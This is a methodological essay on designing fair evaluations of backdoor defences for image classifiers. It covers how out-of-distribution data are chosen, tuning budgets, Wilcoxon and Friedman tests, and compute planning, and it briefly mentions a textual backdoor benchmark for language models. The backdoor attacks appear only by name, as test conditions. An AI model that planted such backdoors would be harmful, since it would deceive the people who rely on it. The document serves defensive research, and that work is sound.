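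Page limits can make testing look narrower than it was. Dao and colleagues tested the same six detectors on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, but their main text gives detection results only for CIFAR-10, citing a lack of space. The FEMNIST results are in the appendix. They include precision and recall but not attack success rate, so they don't show how well each detector kept the backdoor out of the model. BackdoorIndicator's false alarm rate of 99.1 percent comes from the same part of the appendix. It is under the FEMNIST heading, in a table that doesn't name its dataset, so it may not describe the CIFAR-10 tests.

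Papers omit even measurements that take almost no effort, which is the clearest sign of habit. Only about 5 percent report a defence's execution time, though a researcher who has already run the defence needs only a timer to measure it. Measuring clean accuracy takes one pass through the test set. Abad and colleagues suspect that pressure to publish quickly leads to incomplete testing, which would explain some of these omissions, but they offer no direct evidence.

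The amount of computation required explains the number of OOD datasets even less well. Each one requires new training in federated learning, yet the federated tests of Coward and TrojanDam used three and four, about as many as the tests of defences that act on a finished model. Mirzaei and colleagues tried four with TRODO, and Pang and colleagues tried three with distillation. Four papers are too few to establish a pattern, but they give no sign that researchers test more OOD datasets when doing so takes less computation.

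## How to design a fair test across many datasets on a limited budget

Two ways to repair a model are Pang and colleagues' distillation, which can use unlabelled images of anything, and plain fine-tuning, which works best with clean in-distribution (ID) images. Before comparing them, a tester has to decide which images to give each method, and that choice can change which one performs better.

### Two meanings of fairness

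A tester can give every defence the same data, as Wei and colleagues did when they repaired models with one kind of image at a time, so that any difference between the defences comes from the methods. A tester can instead give each defence the data its designers assumed, as Abad and colleagues did, to show what a defender in that situation can expect. Both approaches are reasonable, but if a tester uses the second and puts all the results in one ranking, a defence may come first only because it had better data.

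Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, make a similar complaint about backdoor research on language models. They distinguish three situations, in which the attacker releases a poisoned dataset, a general-purpose model or a model already trained for one task, and argue that mixing them leads to unfair comparisons. Their toolkit, OpenBackdoor, has separate tests for each. For a poisoned dataset, the tester varies the poisoning rate. For a general-purpose model, the tester fine-tunes it on clean data and tries several tasks, because a user would do the same. Most of these rules concern attacks. For defences, they note only that those which filter training data suit the first situation, while those which inspect inputs to a finished model suit all three.

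Extra training data can improve adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand small misleading changes to its input. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard that marks every model trained with extra data, because such data give "a clear advantage". *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) lists the leaderboard's top five models with and without external data. The best model without it classified 57.1 percent of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. The same team reached 65.9 percent with the same architecture and external data. The fifth-best model with external data, at 59.6 percent, also beat every model without it.

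### Whether free images count as an advantage

Defenders can download out-of-distribution (OOD) images for free, and Mirzaei and colleagues call such data "often readily accessible". One could therefore argue for comparing defences that need only OOD images directly with defences that need no images.

If the images are free, however, the other defences should get them too. Fine-tuning and several pruning methods can use photographs from the web. If only one defence gets OOD images when another could have used them, the comparison measures the value of the images as well as that of the method.

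Choosing the images also requires knowing which ones work. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* gives an example from OOD detection, where outlier exposure (training a model on examples of unfamiliar images) worked far better with the 300K Random collection than with images from the much larger YFCC-15M. Both collections are public, so the difference came from picking the right one. Someone who tries four OOD datasets and reports the best result has tuned the defence, just as if they had tried four learning rates.

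### Sorting defences by the data they need

A fair comparison can start with a declaration for each defence. It should state whether the defence needs clean ID images, OOD images, labels or a clean surrogate model, how many images it uses, and whether it also uses them to set thresholds. The tester can then rank defences separately for each kind of defender. A defender with more data can still use a method that needs less, so the groups overlap:

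| The defender has | Scanners to compare | Repair methods to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model | MM-BD | CLP |
| The model and OOD images | MM-BD, TRODO-Zero | CLP, distillation, fine-tuning on external images |
| The model, OOD images and clean ID images | MM-BD, TRODO-Zero, TRODO | CLP, distillation, fine-tuning on either kind of image |

*VanillaBench* (2026) uses overlapping groups of this kind for ordinary image classifiers. It gives one set of statistics for all models and another for those trained without extra data, which it describes as a fairer comparison for robust models that had only the standard training set. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the OpenOOD benchmark, separates methods that train with outlier images from those that don't, and marks the best in each group.

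The definitions should cover synthetic images. One of the top three CIFAR-10 models listed by Croce and colleagues was trained on a million additional synthetic images, but the leaderboard marks it as using no extra data. Synthetic images raise the same problem for backdoor defences, because a generator trained on CIFAR-10 gives the defender indirect access to CIFAR-10. The declaration should say what data the generator was trained on.

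### Giving rivals the same images

A tester can draw images for both fine-tuning and BackdoorIndicator from one source, but the two methods can't share the same files because fine-tuning needs the model's own classes and BackdoorIndicator needs different ones. For a CIFAR-10 model, the tester could use 2,500 ImageNet photographs of animals and vehicles for fine-tuning, and 2,500 photographs of other things for a method that needs unfamiliar classes. Distillation could use either set. Every method would then get the same number of images, at the same size and from the same source.

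Zhang and colleagues show how to check for overlapping classes. They built a set of outlier images for CIFAR models from the 800 ImageNet classes not in Tiny ImageNet. Using WordNet, a database of word meanings, they found and removed 203 classes related to CIFAR's, which left 597. They also removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365, a collection of scenes. By the same standard, monkeys are the only STL-10 class that could serve as unfamiliar data for a CIFAR-10 model.

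A fair test should also run every OOD-based defence once with random noise in place of photographs. Noise has no classes that could overlap with those in the dataset being tested, and defenders can use it without knowing which public collection works. If a defence does as well with noise as with photographs, as Coward did on CIFAR-100, defenders needn't worry much about which OOD data they choose. If it does far worse, as BackdoorIndicator did, its good results depend on suitable images.

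Using noise still involves one small choice, which is how strong to make it. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) describes Gaussian noise as an established substitute for OOD images when tuning a detector, but notes that methods that simulate OOD data have their own settings. The tester should fix the noise strength in advance and use the same strength for every defence.

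### Choosing the images before the test

OOD detection researchers have already encountered the problem of choosing data with the test in view. In the first version of OpenOOD, the outlier images for training included some of the same classes as the test images. Zhang and colleagues write that this silently turned the task into trivial supervised classification. Their new version uses separate classes for training, tuning and testing. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies a stricter rule, under which a method tested on near-OOD data may train only on far-OOD data, and vice versa. The near group often contains fewer examples, so the amount of training data depends on which group is used. A test of backdoor defences can avoid this by fixing the number of training images.

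In a backdoor test, the defence uses the OOD images, so the tester must not choose them by looking at the victim models used to rank the defences. Instead, the tester can set aside some training datasets as development tasks, choose the OOD dataset there, and keep it fixed for the remaining test tasks.

Suppose the development tasks are CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. In TRODO's published scores, STL-10 has the best average on these two, 96.0 percent, so the tester keeps STL-10 fixed when testing on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and PubFig.

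| Scanner and OOD data | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | PubFig | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRODO, frozen choice (STL-10) | 70.9 | 82.0 | 85.4 | 79.4 |
| TRODO, best dataset for each test task | 94.6 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 89.8 |
| MM-BD, no OOD data | 85.2 | 88.5 | 65.7 | 79.8 |

With the best dataset picked afterwards for each task, TRODO leads MM-BD by ten points. With the frozen choice, the two are level.

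The result depends on the choice of development tasks. Of the ten pairs among the five training sets, seven would have led the tester to choose Tiny ImageNet, which does much better on MNIST. The other three pairs, which would have led to STL-10, all contain CIFAR-10 and leave out MNIST. Development tasks should therefore be as varied as the test tasks, with at least one greyscale dataset if the test includes any.

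A tester could also fix a rule in advance for choosing the out-of-distribution dataset, such as "FashionMNIST for greyscale models and Tiny ImageNet for colour models". This is closer to what a sensible defender would do, and it is fair as long as the rule uses only facts that the defender knows. The rule could use input size and class names, but not the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), because calculating it requires the training images.

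### Giving every defence the same amount of tuning

Abad and colleagues recommend running a defence with its default settings if the defences it is compared with also use theirs, and otherwise tuning every defence with equal effort. Defaults save computing time, but they favour defences developed on datasets similar to those in the test. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) compares OOD detectors, most of which were tuned on natural photographs, so instead of using defaults it searches for new settings on each benchmark with the validation images that the benchmark provides for tuning.

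The simplest way to equalise effort across backdoor defences is to give each one the same number of trial configurations on the development tasks. Choosing an OOD dataset counts towards that limit. With 12 configurations each, an OOD-based defence could try four OOD datasets with three settings each, and a defence without OOD data could try 12 settings.

Giving each defence the same number of tuning trials doesn't guarantee equal benefit. A defence with one important setting may be close to its best after 12 trials, while one with six settings is still far from it. The designers' published defaults also reflect earlier tuning that nobody counted. The tester can at least report the default result beside the tuned one, so readers can see how much each defence gained from tuning.

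### Mean and worst results

Zhang and colleagues report separate averages for near-OOD and far-OOD data. Their CIFAR-10 benchmark has two near-OOD datasets and four far-OOD ones, so a single average would give the far-OOD group twice the weight of the near-OOD group. Tests of backdoor defences should report the two groups separately for the same reason, and should also report the worst result.

On MNIST models, TRODO averaged 87.3 percent over its four OOD datasets, two points ahead of MM-BD, but TRODO's worst result was 14 points behind MM-BD. The recommendation would therefore be TRODO based on the average alone, but MM-BD based on the worst result alone.

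For attacks, the worst case should count most, because the attacker picks the attack. Croce and colleagues therefore also report the result of any outside attack that lowers a model's score below what their standard attacks give. But the defender picks the OOD images and has no reason to pick the worst. The average score estimates what a defender would get by choosing blindly from the tester's list, and a cautious defender can use the worst score to see how badly the choice could go. The score with the frozen dataset is closest to what an informed defender would get, so it should decide the main ranking.

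### The dataset as the unit of comparison

Researchers usually want to know whether a defence that outperforms another in the test would also do so on other datasets. For that purpose, each training dataset counts as one observation, however many models the tester trained on it.

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods. For example, TRODO-Zero's lead over MM-BD was −4.3 percentage points on MNIST, 5.4 on CIFAR-10, 5.2 on GTSRB, −13.0 on CIFAR-100 and 7.5 on PubFig. The tester ranks these leads by size, ignoring the signs, so 4.3 gets rank 1 and 13.0 gets rank 5. The ranks of TRODO-Zero's losses add up to 6 and those of its wins to 9.

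If the scanners were equally good, each lead would be as likely to be positive as negative, so all $2^5 = 32$ patterns of signs would be equally likely. In 26 of them, the two sums differ by at least as much as they do here. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large by chance, is therefore 26/32, or 0.81, so the test gives no reason to prefer either scanner.

The most extreme outcome is that one defence wins on every dataset. With $n$ datasets and no ties, only two of the $2^n$ patterns are that extreme, one for each defence, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

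$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{2^{n}} = 2^{1-n}$$

| Datasets | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 0.0039 |

With three datasets, the usual number in papers on backdoor defences, p can't fall below 0.25 even if one defence wins on all of them. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.05 takes at least six. TRODO beat UMD on all five training sets by an average of 15 points, with 320 models per set, and p is still 0.0625. The lead is far too large to be due to the chance selection of models, but five datasets are too few for this test to establish that it would hold on others.

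With six datasets, a defence must win on every one to be significant at the 0.05 level. If it wins on five and loses on the sixth by the smallest margin of the six, p rises to 0.0625.

### Several rivals at once

When one defence is compared with seven rivals, any of the seven comparisons could produce a "significant" result by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, giving $0.05/7 \approx 0.007$. A p-value that low requires at least nine datasets. A tester with six should name one main rival before the test and treat the other comparisons as descriptive.

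To compare many methods together, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, followed by further tests to find out which methods differ. The tester ranks the $k$ defences on each of $N$ datasets and calculates each defence's average rank $R_j$. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left(\sum_{j} R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right)$$

It is zero when all the average ranks are equal and grows as they differ more. *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”* (2008) adds more powerful procedures for comparing every method with every other, and a simple way to adjust the p-values.

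In follow-up tests based on average ranks, the result of comparing two defences can depend on which others were included. Adding three defences that always rank between A and B would widen the gap in average rank between A and B, even if the results for A and B stayed the same. Pairwise Wilcoxon tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, avoid this problem.

### Why repetitions can't replace datasets

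Testing a defence ten times on each of three datasets gives 30 results, but they aren't 30 separate pieces of evidence about how the defence would do on other data. The repetitions only measure how much results vary when someone retrains the same model on the same data.

Let $\sigma_D$ be the spread of a defence's true lead from one dataset to another, and $\sigma_R$ the random spread between repetitions. With $n_D$ datasets and $n_S$ repetitions on each, the standard error of the average lead is

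$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_D^2}{n_D} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{n_D\,n_S}}$$

More repetitions shrink only the second term. For illustration, take $\sigma_D = 10$ points and $\sigma_R = 6$. Thirty results then give the following precision:

| Datasets | Repetitions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 15 | 2 | 2.8 |

Even unlimited repetitions on three datasets would leave a standard error of 5.8 points. Treating attacks as extra datasets is the same mistake. Six datasets with three attacks each make 18 pairs, and a defence that won on all 18 would appear to have a p-value below 0.00001. But the three results from one dataset tend to be correlated, so the tester should average them and run the test on the six averages.

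Zhang and colleagues note that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from a larger collection, Tiny Images. A defence that suits one may well suit the other, so a test that uses both is less varied than its number of datasets suggests.

Repetitions are worth some of the budget, partly because they make the worst result more reliable. Suppose a defence works equally well with a near and a far OOD set, and single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points. The lower of two single results will on average be 3.4 points too low by chance. Averaging five runs on each set before comparing them reduces this error to 1.5 points. Without repetitions, reporting the worst result would put OOD-based defences at a disadvantage against rivals that get only one score.

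### Sharing victim models

The safest way to save compute is to train each victim model once and run every defence on it. This also makes the comparison more precise, because a backdoor that is unusually hard to defend against affects all the defences alike. Researchers can also share models between papers, as they do with TrojAI's collections. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* similarly reuses OpenOOD's published CIFAR classifiers.

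Researchers can't share trained victim models to test defences that act during training. Where sharing is possible, new methods may come to suit the shared models in particular if everyone tests on the same few. Croce and colleagues suspect that this has happened with attacks on image classifiers, because researchers had repeatedly tested those attacks on the same two public defences. Within a single study, the five repetitions should use five separately trained victim models, because running a defence five times on one model shows only the variation caused by the defence's own randomness.

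### Screening in stages

A tester can first try many defences on one or two small datasets, then run the full test on only the best. Trying sixteen defences on two datasets against three attacks, with no repetitions, takes 96 runs. This screening could drop a defence that does badly on small images but would have done well on large ones.

Screening methods on one dataset can eliminate the method that does best on another. Zhang and colleagues compared 20 OOD detectors that work on an already trained classifier, using a score for which guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. With near-OOD data on CIFAR-10, KNN came first with 90.6 and ASH came 16th with 75.3. On ImageNet-1K, ASH came first with 78.2 and KNN came 15th of 19 with 71.1. A screening round that kept only the top half on CIFAR-10 would have eliminated ASH before it was tested on ImageNet-1K.

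They also offer a better dataset for screening, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K that takes less computing. ASH ranked sixth of 20 on it, so it would have passed the screening round. These methods detect unfamiliar images and are not backdoor defences, but screening on a small dataset can wrongly eliminate a backdoor defence too. Meta-Sift ruined the models on CIFAR-100, so a screening round there would have eliminated it before it was tested on ImageNet-1K, where it succeeded.

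Screening is less risky if the small datasets include one that resembles the final test. The tester should also leave the screening results out of the final averages, because a defence that passed screening partly by luck would otherwise get an inflated final score.

### Running only part of the grid

Instead of testing every combination, a tester can choose a balanced part of the grid. Statisticians call this a fractional design. With three attacks, three OOD datasets and three poisoning rates, the full grid has 27 combinations. Nine are enough to pair every attack with every OOD dataset once and to use each poisoning rate once with every attack and every OOD dataset:

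| | OOD dataset 1 | OOD dataset 2 | OOD dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | low | medium | high |
| Attack B | medium | high | low |
| Attack C | high | low | medium |

This works only if each factor has its own separate effect, but attacks and OOD datasets interacted in Pang and colleagues' distillation tests. The example below uses two of their attacks, two of their OOD datasets and two poisoning rates, and assumes a tester ran only half of the possible combinations. The attack success rates (ASR) are theirs, but the poisoning rates are invented and have no effect.

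| Attack | OOD dataset | Poisoning rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | GTSRB | low | 6.7 |
| Blended | Tiny ImageNet | high | 61.8 |
| WaNet | GTSRB | high | 83.9 |
| WaNet | Tiny ImageNet | low | 7.6 |

The average attack success rate is 7.2 percent at the low poisoning rate and 72.9 percent at the high rate. The tester would conclude that heavier poisoning defeats the defence, when the real cause is that the defence fails against a different attack with each OOD dataset. The tester should therefore run every attack with every OOD dataset and keep other conditions equal. To stay within budget, the tester should cut back on factors they care less about and avoid strong claims about those factors.

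Croce and colleagues save computation by running the four attacks in their standard test in sequence, each only on the images on which the earlier attacks failed. One successful attack is enough to count an image as vulnerable, so running the remaining attacks on it would add no information. A tester who only wants to know whether a defence meets some minimum standard with every OOD dataset could likewise stop at the first failure, but would then have no average to report.

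### Sixty days of computing

At 87 minutes per run, the average in Abad and colleagues' study, 60 days of computing pay for

$$\frac{60 \times 24 \times 60}{87} \approx 990 \text{ runs}$$

To compare one OOD-based repair method with several rivals, a tester needs at least six training datasets for a significant result. The tester chooses three attacks that differ as much as possible, such as Blended, WaNet and a clean-label attack, and repeats everything five times. The tester runs the OOD-based method with a near-OOD set, a far-OOD set and noise.

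| | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| OOD-based defence | 6 datasets × 3 attacks × 5 repetitions × 3 OOD sets | 270 |
| Each rival without OOD data | 6 datasets × 3 attacks × 5 repetitions | 90 |
| Seven rivals | 7 × 90 | 630 |
| Total | | 900 |

The budget covers seven rival defences, with about 90 runs left over. But if two rivals can also use OOD images and receive the same three sets, the three OOD-based defences need 810 runs in total. That leaves room for only two other rivals, so the test covers five defences instead of eight.

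The spare 90 runs are also too few for a real project. If errors, adjustments and preparation take up 22 percent of the computing, as in Abad and colleagues' study, 60 days will yield about 770 usable runs. Testing the OOD-based defence and five rivals that use no OOD data would take 720 of them. The remaining 50 would just cover a small development stage of 48 runs, trying four configurations of each of the six defences on two further datasets, with one attack and no repetitions. The four configurations of the OOD-based defence would each use a different OOD set, two near and two far. The better of each pair would go on to the test, and the better of those two would decide the main ranking.

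Shared victim models change the budget considerably. The original plan with seven rivals needs 90 victim models and 900 repairs. At 60 minutes per model and 27 per repair, these take

$$\frac{90 \times 60 + 900 \times 27}{24 \times 60} \approx 21 \text{ days}$$

Extending the test to nine datasets would take 31 days, or about 40 with the same allowance for errors and preparation. Nine datasets are enough to test all seven rivals with the Bonferroni correction, so the tester should use the saved time to add datasets before adding repetitions. Finding nine suitable datasets may be harder than fitting them into the budget. Several of the standard small datasets are closely related, and the tester can't use the same dataset as both OOD data and the training set for one model.

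Even the larger plan leaves out a lot. It uses one network architecture and one poisoning rate, and it probably can't include ImageNet-1K. With only one near set and one far set, it can't measure how results vary within either group. It doesn't test attackers who know about the defence and try to evade it. It also omits clean models. Adding them to the six-dataset plan as a fourth condition beside the three attacks would take another 300 runs.

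The plan wouldn't work for testing scanners, because it provides only 15 backdoored models for each training dataset and no clean ones. If a scanner caught 80 percent of the backdoors, the standard error on one dataset would be about ten percentage points, and the false alarm rate couldn't be measured. A tester with 60 days for scanners would do better to spend them scanning an existing collection of models.
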